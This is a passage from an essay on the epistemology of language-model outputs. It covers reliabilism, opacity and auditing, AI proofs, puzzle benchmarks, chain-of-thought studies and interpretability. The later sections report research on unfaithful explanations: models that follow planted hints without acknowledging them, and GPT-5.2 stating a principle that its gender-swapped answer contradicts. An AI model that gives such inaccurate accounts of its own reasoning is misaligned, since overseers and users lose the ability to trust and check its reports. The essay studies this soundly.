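Philosophers argued about a version of this disagreement long before LLMs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief's justification depends on the process that caused it, a theory called reliabilism. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, so they justify the beliefs they produce, whereas guesswork and wishful thinking do not. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief could not have been false, but it is unjustified. Goldman leaves open whether someone with a justified belief can say what justifies it. Reliabilism does not specify how often a process must be right, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests that it must be right well over half the time.

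Sellars (1956), in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, argued that knowledge requires more than reliable responses. Someone who reliably says "This is green" in front of green things may have no more knowledge than a thermometer, which gives correct readings without knowing the temperature. To know that the thing is green, the speaker must also know that such remarks, in normal conditions, are a reliable sign of something green. For Sellars, calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

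Suppose that an opaque system gives the correct dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and that three people believe it. A nurse believes it because it appeared on the screen, and has never considered whether the system is reliable. If it is, simple reliabilism implies that the nurse's belief is justified, but Sellars would not call it knowledge. The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with a similar case, about a perfectly reliable clairvoyant named Norman who has no evidence that he is clairvoyant. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was obviously unjustified.

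A pharmacist trusts the system's dose because the system was right in 490 of 500 past cases. This seems to satisfy both standards, at least for the belief that the dose is probably correct. The pharmacist knows that the system's answers reliably indicate the right dose, which is the sort of fact Sellars asks for, and does not need to know how the network works. Sellars's standard may therefore support critics who deny that the model knows the dose, but it allows the pharmacist to know it by using the model.

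The pharmacist still has little to tell a patient who asks why the dose is so low. The system's being right 98% of the time is a reason to trust the dose, but it doesn't explain it. A kidney specialist could say that the patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly, so a normal dose would build up in the blood. The patient could reply that the kidney test results were someone else's. Reliability can justify relying on an answer without giving the person it affects a reason they can contest.

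A track record also depends on how people describe the process that produced it, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. If the 500 cases include ten dialysis patients and the system got only those ten wrong, it was right about 98% of doses overall but none of the doses for dialysis patients. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) tries to deal with such averages by proposing a "reliance certificate" for each recommendation, but it does not assume that a certificate will perfectly match the support the recommendation actually has.

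People can also easily build up a track record that gives no evidence of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as accurate. After enough readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but she would have decided the same about a broken one. Someone who asks a chatbot whether its last answer was correct is in much the same position, unless the check uses independent evidence.

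Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adapts reliabilism to opaque algorithms and argues that even a good score on independent labels may not be enough to justify believing an algorithm's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police from people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was probably not just memorised noise. Durán denies that these results could justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. He also requires evidence of sound scientific practice, relevant expertise and scrutiny by a scientific community.

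This is sensible, but it departs somewhat from Goldman. If the network stayed accurate on new faces everywhere, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its verdicts. Durán rejects them however accurate the network is, apparently because nobody has a good scientific reason to connect facial features with crime. His version of reliabilism seems to require that someone can give reasons for relying on the algorithm, even if nobody can see inside it.

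### Using what nobody understands

Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, tries to combine the two standards. Nobody can check everything, so commuters cross a bridge without knowing the equations, and engineers use equations that others established. This works because some people in each field understand the reasons behind its standards and can revise those standards when something goes wrong. Hila argues that LLMs reliably pass on what people have already worked out but have no access to the reasons behind it.

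Training may also lose some of what people worked out. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a body of writing more consistently than its sources or the evidence against particular claims. Anyone checking the summary needs those sources and that evidence, which is a good argument for showing the guideline passage next to it.

Hila's main worry becomes more serious as the systems improve. If a chatbot is nearly always right, people have less reason to learn the subject, and fewer of them can catch the mistakes that remain. Suppose that five drafts in a hundred contain an error and clinicians catch four of them, so one gets through. A better model then makes only one error in a hundred drafts, but the clinicians have stopped reading them, so one error still gets through. Patients are no safer, and if the next version is worse,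 the clinicians won't notice.

Those numbers are invented, and Hila does not measure any such decline. Hila also accepts that people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves if reliable knowledge stopped growing. AI systems have now proved theorems nobody had proved before, which makes it hard to maintain that LLMs only pass on what people have already worked out.

Hila's *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026) treats machine-checked AI proofs as the clearest case of reliable knowledge that people can use without understanding. But *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that even then a person has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. A clinician has no proof checker for most decisions about a patient, and so has to understand much more.

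In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser focuses on the institutions that do the checking. He calls a process opaque if the responsible person cannot follow its steps in time to act. Opacity therefore depends on who is looking and when, as *Grounds for trust* (2019) also stresses. A refrigerator may be opaque to its owner but not to a repairer, whereas at present neither users nor engineers can follow an LLM's steps as it produces an answer.

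Governments have long had to manage this sort of ignorance. A ruler cannot be everywhere, so he relies on officials, on auditors to check the officials, and on courts and scientists to settle disputed facts, such as which property deed is valid. Schliesser argues that LLMs make the offices that need auditing more opaque and are also entering the courts and universities that certify facts. This creates more checking work and may leave fewer people with the skills to do it. If an auditor uses the same model that wrote the report under audit, the check may be no better than Roxanne's.

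The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that people who rely on human experts face much the same opacity. Schliesser agreed, because he thinks LLMs intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new kind. But he also thinks they make it harder to learn from failure. After a plane crash, investigators can use flight recorders and sometimes reassemble the wreckage. LLMs have no equivalent, he writes, so people may know that an output contributed to a disaster without being sure which prompt or internal state caused it.

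This underrates an advantage of software that another commenter noted: people can investigate strange behaviour by asking related test questions. They can rerun a prompt many times with small changes, as Jo did with the car wash question, whereas they can't repeat an aircraft crash. To do this after an accident, investigators would need the original prompt, any documents the system retrieved and the same version of the model. Bryson's demand for records is therefore more important for LLMs, even though the records cannot explain everything.

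### What the checkers need

Cabitza and Colombo say that users must keep the competence, access and authority to verify what a system produces. The clinician with the guideline system has to know enough medicine to notice when a passage does not apply to this patient, and be able to open the whole guideline and reject a draft without getting into trouble for being slow. The clinician also needs enough time, because a signature gives little assurance that the draft was checked if reading the passage takes four minutes and the schedule allows one.

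People do not always check carefully, even when they could. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, paying people for accuracy only partly undid the effect of wrong AI advice. Signing a medical record is a different task, so the effect may be smaller or larger in a clinic. Cabitza and Colombo want evaluations to measure how well people detect errors, recover sources and decline to answer when they use these systems. A hospital could measure error detection by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its clinicians catch.

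If clinicians catch few of the errors in the drafts, a signature mainly identifies someone to blame. The hospital might fix that by giving them more time or a better display, but it also has to keep training people who can do the checking, because today's trainees will be the senior clinicians in twenty years. A trainee who has only countersigned drafts may not notice a mistake that someone who has calculated hundreds of doses might catch.

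## Do language models reason?

Whether LLMs reason matters in practice because how much checking a model's draft needs depends partly on how the model produced it. A model that works out a dose from the patient's weight and kidney function should cope with an unusual patient, but one that repeats the most common dose for the drug will fail for that patient. Whether LLMs reason may depend on what "reasoning" means. People use the word for solving problems that require inference, for a certain kind of inner process, and for the visible chain of thought.

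### Theorems

The best results come from mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold-medal score. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who are usually critical of LLMs, wrote that even very successful scientists may keep such a medal on their CVs all their lives (cited in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Quanta Magazine).

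Still, the people who set Olympiad problems know the answers, and contestants prepare on similar ones, whereas an open research problem has no known solution to remember. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid so that many of its diagonals have length one, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could prevent this.

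The model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, it found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance one, where δ is a positive number that stays fixed as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's construction uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more differences of length one. Number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for points on a plane.

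Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software to steer it through proof strategies. In an article on Erdős's problems, Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

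In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on certain problems. Its research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had read and understood the proof. The proof also has a certificate from the proof-checking program Lean.

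The unit distance proof recombines known techniques, which is how Quattrociocchi and colleagues explained earlier successes. But specialists had known those techniques for decades and missed the connection, and finding it solved a problem they could not. Thomas Bloom, who contributed to the companion paper, asked himself whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem and answered with a "moderated yes".

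These proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the one the model solved. Mathematicians can discard a hundred wrong proofs and keep the right one because they can tell which proof is correct. But a housing office that uses a model to rank a hundred repairs needs most of the rankings to be right the first time.

### Simple mistakes

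LLMs also fail at things that schoolchildren manage. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) catalogues many examples, including the "reversal curse". Suppose a model's training text always names a certain obscure novel before its author, Jane Smith. The model may name Smith when a user asks who wrote the novel, yet fail to name the novel when a user asks what Smith wrote. Researchers mostly blame training models to predict text in only one direction, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, did not have the problem.

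Language models sometimes get the first digit of a product right and the last digit wrong, even though the last digit is much easier to work out. For example, 4,317 × 6,258 has to end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. A model that gets the first digit right but misses the last is probably estimating rather than calculating.

Models' answers can also change when a tester renames the people in a word problem or reorders the options in a multiple-choice question. These changes don't affect the logic of the problem, so a model that relied on logic alone would give the same answer. Many of the studies that Song and colleagues cover used models from 2025 or earlier, so their catalogue is a poor guide to what a current model gets wrong. But new examples keep turning up, such as the car wash question.

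A high score can hide this kind of weakness. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied reasoning models on visual puzzles that resemble analogies. The models did very well, but Quanta Magazine reports that they used "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose, to take an invented example, that the intended rule is "remove the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example happens to be red. A model that removes the red shape will be right on those examples but wrong when the largest shape is blue.

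Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search in which each step depends on what earlier steps found. From a problem x, the system computes a first state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, and it stops at the first state that meets a condition set by the problem. The steps and their number are not fixed in advance. A system can also get the right answer without such a search, through memory or association. For example, if a question asks where to find people and offers "populated areas" as an option, the system can choose it by associating people with populated areas.

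Whether a model needs to reason through a problem or can rely on memory or association depends on what it saw in training. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to work out the fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to apply a familiar pattern. The unit distance proof is hard to explain by memory or simple association, but for most questions nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what was in the training data. Researchers who want to find out whether a model is reasoning therefore need problems whose difficulty they can control.

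### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried this with puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They distrusted published competition problems because models had done worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants had done better in 2025. One possible reason is that the models had already seen the 2024 problems.

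The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, with the help of a third peg and without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the n − 1 discs above it have to go to the spare peg. The largest disc then moves once, and the others go back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

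M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

This gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves for one to four discs, and 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The method is the same for any number of discs, so adding discs makes the solution longer but requires no new idea.

Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even with the solution method in the prompt, the models broke down at about the same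 size.

Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Lawsen credits to the model Claude Opus, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. With fifteen discs, the limit of 64,000 tokens allowed fewer than two tokens per move, too few to name a disc and two pegs, so no model could have written out the full solution even if it could solve the puzzle. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models did well.

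Some of the other puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the crossing is impossible, but the scoring counted those attempts as failures.

Lawsen is right about the largest puzzles, but models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with only eight discs, where the 255-move solution would fit easily within their output limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven moves.

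Occasional slips could account for much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it will complete 255 moves 77% of the time, 1,023 moves 36% of the time and 32,767 moves practically never. A person copying out that many moves would probably slip too. But a constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude made more than a hundred correct moves before its first error with ten discs, but fewer than fifty with twelve, so something about the larger puzzle made it less accurate from the start.

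The failure to benefit from being given the solution method counts less against the models than it might seem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and they had probably learned the method already. They had trouble carrying it out. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory got similar results, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

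It is less clear how newer models would do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk of training that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have. He gave no scores, but said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The unit distance proof is some evidence for his claim, since one bad step invalidates a long argument. However, a model that can find a surprising proof might still lose track when repeating the same move a thousand times.

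### Whether the written steps do the work

Reasoning models solve more problems than models that answer at once. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that it is wishful to conclude that the models do so by working through the steps they write. They agree that the tokens in these steps help, but doubt that this is because of what the tokens mean to a human reader.

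Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of the word "aha" in the output of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the model's developers described as a moment of insight. They object that the step after "aha" differs from the one before only in having one more token to work from. They also point out that an early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. When DeepSeek retrained the model to produce readable English, its accuracy fell.

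The main evidence is an experiment in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example consisted of a maze, a record of a search through it, and a correct path. The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest sum of steps taken to reach it and estimated distance to the goal. A program can check such a record line by line, but it cannot do the same for pages of English.

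The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze was paired with the record of a search through a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, a model trained only on mazes and paths solved 10.0%, one trained with the correct records solved 79.9%, and one trained with the shuffled records solved 83.3%. In another version of the experiment, on a type of maze that the models had not trained on, the model trained with shuffled records solved 95.4% and the one trained with correct records solved 62.1%.

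A record of a search through a different maze contains no information about the walls of the maze being solved. The model with shuffled records therefore cannot have found its path by following what it wrote, and must have computed the path in its hidden states. Reinforcement learning did not make the models' answers more consistent with their written records. In one case, it raised the accuracy of a model with correct records from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

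Correct steps may still sometimes affect a model's answer. Before that extra training, the best model trained on correct records wrote a fully valid one for 97.7% of the mazes it solved, and it may well have used them. To find out, someone would have to change a line in its record and see whether the path changed. When the researchers mixed correct and shuffled records in the training data, accuracy dropped, and it recovered only as shuffled records came to make up most of the data. Kambhampati and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. But the result would also be expected if models rely on records that are usually right and make mistakes when some of them are wrong.

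If irrelevant text can help a model answer, perhaps any tokens would. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. In one task, a model had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both columns. Small models did badly on long lists when they had to answer at once, but they got every answer right when dots came first.

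Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. The network can add the first and second numbers at one dot and the first and third at another, and its next layer can check for a number that cancels each sum. The calculations at different dots can run in parallel. However, the models needed training examples that spelled out the sums of pairs to learn this method. Examples in which each step built on the last did not help.

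There is also a theoretical reason why dots cannot generally replace written steps. A transformer that writes only dots, or nothing, before its answer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those it can split into parts and work on simultaneously. Working out whether a railway network connects two stations is thought to lie outside this class. A transformer that writes down results and reads them back can solve more problems, and in an idealised setting, as Nwadike and colleagues explain, t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of any computation. For problems with long chains of dependent steps, then, the model has to write down some intermediate results, though not necessarily in a form that people can read.

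Large models have since become able to use dots without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 questions like "if x is 51 and y is 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" and did not let it write any steps. It got 31% right without dots and 61% with them. They also asked it to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Dots helped only slightly. In the model's hidden states, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the hidden states still contained both numbers but not the sum.

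Brauer and colleagues then copied the hidden states at the dots from one set of equations into another with a different value of y. The visible text stayed the same, but the answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer to the other question. This weakens the argument about "aha", because although the token itself adds very little, later steps can also use whatever the network computed at that position, which may add much more.

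The same study suggests that writing out the steps changes how a model does a calculation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it down. When it wrote dots instead, the values were spread out in much the same order as when it answered in one go. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley, whose work Quanta Magazine describes, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps that reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer, which leaves many steps that did affect it.

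Kambhampati guesses that a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the words add material to the context that makes a correct answer more likely, and it hardly matters what they are. Jo's car wash runs fit the idea that the added words help, but they suggest that the content does matter, since success was associated with writing about the car rather than the person. Even when a chain of thought helps, it may not give the true reasons for an answer, because a step can affect the answer without accurately explaining it.

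### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Language models make some inferences without writing out any steps, and researchers can test for this by changing the network's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might simply have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" often go with "Austin".

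To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", components that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which. In the copy, the Dallas features activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Since the copy might be misleading, they also interfered with the same concepts in the real model. It named the capitals of other states when they suppressed the Dallas features, and gave words that were not capitals when they suppressed the "capital" features.

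In the most telling test, the researchers replaced the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, which they had found by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The prompt still contained "Dallas", but the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer, although the tracing showed such a link operating alongside the two-step route.

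Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in rhyming verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two, and interfering with them there changed how the second line ended. They saw such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Although the model produces one token at a time, its choice of each can depend on a word several tokens ahead.

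The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small part of what the network does. The examples show that an LLM can pass through a middle step and use it, but not how often it does so. Song and colleagues describe many cases in which models know two facts but fail to combine them, and the wrong sums in Brauer and colleagues' experiment show what this failure can look like inside a model.

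### Imitation and inference

Some philosophers would say that none of this is reasoning yet, but Kempt and Lavie think that reasoning can be purely a matter of behaviour. On their view, a system that solves a problem by imitating a person thinking it through has reasoned. People do this too. For example, someone can learn long division as a routine and get the right answers for years without understanding why it works.

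Kempt and Lavie argue that the parrot comparison suited early language models but not reasoning models, which can use their own output to notice and correct mistakes. They also worry that people who think of LLMs as parrots will underestimate them and see less need to regulate them. They acknowledge, however, that simulated reasoning lacks common sense and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

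The swapped records are awkward for this view, though Kempt and Lavie do not discuss them. Their argument requires the imitation to produce the answer, and it did not in those maze models, which imitated a search through one maze and found a path through another. If anything in that process was reasoning, it was the hidden computation. Kempt and Lavie's view is more plausible for problems that a transformer can solve only by writing intermediate results, because there the model needs the text to reach the answer.

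Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people can reject a claim as impossible because they have theories about what causes what, while an LLM only relates inputs to outputs. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people rarely reason like Newton and mostly go by experience. That is true, but ordinary experience is enough to know that a car has to be at the car wash. GLM-5.1 recognised many of Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks as impossible but went ahead with them anyway, which is a different gap from the one Felin and Holweg describe.

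Paul Boghossian holds that someone infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason, so good behaviour is not enough. This condition is meant to distinguish inference from one thought merely setting off another. The thought that it is Thursday might make someone think of fish because their school canteen always served it that day, but they have not inferred anything about fish. The Dallas experiment shows that the model's representation of Texas helps to cause the answer "Austin", but does not by itself show that the model takes one to support the other.

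It is hard to say what would show this, because "taking" is puzzling even in people. If it means having a further belief, there is a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Suppose someone believes P and believes that if P then Q. To infer Q, they would also have to believe that these two beliefs support Q. But that belief is a third premise, so they would need a fourth belief, that the first three support Q, and so on. At some point, a reasoner has to move from the premises to the conclusion without a further belief. Boghossian is aware of the regress and explains inference in terms of following a rule.

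An LLM might follow a rule in something like this sense if it applied the rule to unfamiliar cases, corrected its own breaches and gave up a conclusion when its support disappeared. Models that prove new theorems seem to apply rules to unfamiliar cases. Models whose answers to a word problem change with the names in it are relying partly on something other than the rules, and the same model may do both. Tracing an LLM's features cannot settle whether it has beliefs at all, and so whether it could take one thing to support another.

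A hospital can still test for the signs of reasoning it cares about. It can change a patient's kidney function in the notes and check whether the dose the model recommends changes as it should, then change the patient's surname and check whether the dose stays the same.

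## Can a model explain its own answers?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its answer cannot show what determined that answer. If the hospital asked the model why it recommended that dose, instead of testing how the dose changes with the patient's kidney function, it would get a clear explanation that might be good medicine. But if Sarkar is right, the explanation would not show what actually determined the dose.

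A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other output. A true account of how it reached an answer would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the activity inside the network. According to Sarkar, the model has no access to these while it writes, so it can only produce the kind of text that usually follows a request for an explanation. Sarkar calls this an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but it does not connect the explanation to the process that produced the answer.

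For example, in 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it used two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and added the tens. The researchers suspect that the model learned to describe addition from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way to add.

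The school method is fine as a justification, since anyone can use it to check that the answer is 95. But it would mislead an engineer trying to predict when the model will get a sum wrong, because the engineer would look for forgotten carries instead of bad estimates.

The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the claim about access. Brauer and colleagues' experiment with dots showed that a model can use hidden states from earlier positions in the text. These include the positions where it worked out its answer, so it may have some of the relevant information while it writes an explanation. The addition case shows that it may not use this information, and only experiments can show how often it does.

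### Planted hints

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what caused the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues addressed this by introducing a possible cause themselves, and many researchers have since used the same method. Researchers ask a model the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely reason, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

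Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, and Young counted how often the chain of thought in those runs acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young also cites an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

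These percentages depend a good deal on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. This gap is too small to explain the difference between 40% and 90%, but it makes comparisons between studies doubtful.

A model's chain of thought can also reveal influences that its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the influence about two thirds of the time, while someone who read the chains of thought would have missed it far less often. However, a short final answer isn't always meant as an explanation.

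*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2026) makes a good objection to hint tests: leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that hint tests classed as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

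Suppose a doctor mentions to a model that she suspects gout, and the model then diagnoses gout, citing several signs in the patient's notes. Those signs may have led to the diagnosis, even if the model picked them out because of her remark, so its explanation could be accurate but incomplete. The doctor would still want to know that her suspicion had influenced the result, because otherwise she might treat it as an independent second opinion.

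The second objection is that the test is becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that the strongest models now tend to ignore such hints, leaving no influence for their explanations to disclose. Anthropic retired its version of the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ignoring hints is an improvement, but it doesn't show that a model explains its answers any better.

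### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose a way to test explanations without tricking the model. If an explanation faithfully states the criteria behind an answer, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model says that a 45-year-old man probably doesn't have heart disease because he is fairly young. A reader would then expect a different answer for a 70-year-old man with the same test results, and can check whether the model gives one.

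The researchers took cases from seven datasets and asked 18 models to choose between two answers for each. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon leave, or which pedestrians a car should hit. The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two features, which gave them 7,000 pairs. Five models then acted as readers. Each reader predicted a model's answer to the second case twice, once after seeing only the model's answer to the first case and once after also seeing its explanation.

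If A₀ is the readers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is the share of readers' errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, wrong predictions fall from 20 in a hundred to 14, so the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30. An explanation that doesn't change accuracy scores 0, and one that lowers it scores below 0.

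Every model's explanations helped, with a normalized gain of 11% to 37% and an increase in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even with the best explanations, nearly two thirds of the errors remained. Some errors were unavoidable, since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. But Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models and found that a perfect reader could have achieved gains of 78% and 91%, while the actual gains were about 35%.

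Any sensible comment on the case might help a reader, so a gain alone does not show that a model has special information about its own decisions. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from outside models.

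This is evidence against Sarkar's view that self-explanations have no special connection to what they explain, but the connection is weak. The advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families, so outsiders who knew just the question and the answer could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues also allow that models may have learned about their own habits during training. In that case, the explanations would contain some self-knowledge, but it wouldn't come from observing how the model reached the particular answer.

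Some explanations were much worse than the average. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures.

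The researchers then swapped the genders, so that going straight on would kill the women. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although the principle it had stated implied going straight on. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way here. This pair of answers shows that a principle given in an explanation may do little to constrain the next answer, but it can't prove that gender made the difference, because answers vary between runs.

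Mayne and colleagues think the models gave misleading explanations mostly because they have trouble putting complicated criteria into words. Hidden prejudice does not seem to cause most of these explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing their education or occupation did. Still, explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

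This test and Sarkar's argument rely on different ideas of what makes an explanation faithful. "I carried the one" is a false account of what the network did, but someone who believed it would correctly predict that the model will answer 94 when asked for 36 plus 58. For many purposes a good prediction is enough. A tenant who wants to know whether an earlier complaint would have moved her repair up the list doesn't need to know about hidden states. But Mayne and colleagues warn that their results are averages from settings in which models had no clear incentive to mislead. Those results are a poor guide to what would happen if a model had such an incentive.

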